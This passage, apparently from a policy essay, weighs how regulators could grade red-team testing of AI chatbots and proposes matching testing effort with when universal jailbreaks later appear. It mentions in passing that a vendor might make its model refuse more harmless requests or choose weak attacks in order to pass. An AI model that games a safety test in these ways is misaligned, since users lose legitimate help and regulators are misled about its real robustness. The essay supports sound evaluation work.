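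| Pass mark | Prepare for the known attacks, refuse more harmless requests, retake the test | Choose weak attacks to please the client |
| Effort threshold | Make attacks slower, or hire slow testers | Take longer, especially if paid by the hour |
| No grade | Fewer reasons to hide faults, but less pressure to fix them | Report embarrassing findings freely |

For a release decision, an effort threshold seems the best of the three because it sets a minimum on how much work an attacker has to do, and making a product slower to break usually makes it safer. The regulator would have to choose the testers, though, since a vendor could otherwise meet the threshold by hiring a bad team. Paying a bonus for an early break would give the testers a reason to hurry. The size of the prize matters too. Sharma and colleagues admit that their testers might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

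An effort threshold also goes out of date. The ten-minute jailbreak was quick because somebody had already published it, so a product that takes hours to break today may take only minutes after one forum post. The regulator would need to repeat a short test with newly published attacks, and FAR.AI's floor would suit this well.

### Matching tests with later breaks

All of this assumes that systems that survive a red team for longer also tend to survive real attackers for longer. That seems plausible, but nobody appears to have published the records that would show it.

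Collecting this data would be fairly simple. Before each release, the developer would record the hours of testing, the testers' skills, the kind of request and the result. Afterwards, somebody would note when the first universal jailbreak for that kind of request appeared in public, in outside research or in the developer's logs. Suppose 20 products had survived more than 100 hours of testing and another 20 had broken within ten. If five of the first group and 15 of the second fell to a universal jailbreak within 90 days of release, an effort threshold would be well worth having. If the figures were 12 and 14, the threshold would require a lot of testing for very little benefit.

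The comparison would have to treat different kinds of request separately. Davies describes models that look robust in their developers' reports, but people quickly post toxic output from them online because the developers had focused on a few severe harms. The comparison would also have to account for popularity, since a famous chatbot attracts more attackers than an obscure one.

Secret breaks are the hardest to record, since a criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to announce it. Developers could find some by searching old conversations for each newly discovered technique. They can't do this for models that people run on their own computers, so the records would cover hosted products best.

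The UK AI Security Institute could start soon, because it already has records of how long a number of systems took to break. It could publish each time with the date of the first public break, without naming the product. Even a few dozen pairs would show whether the system that took seven hours outlasted the one that took ten minutes.
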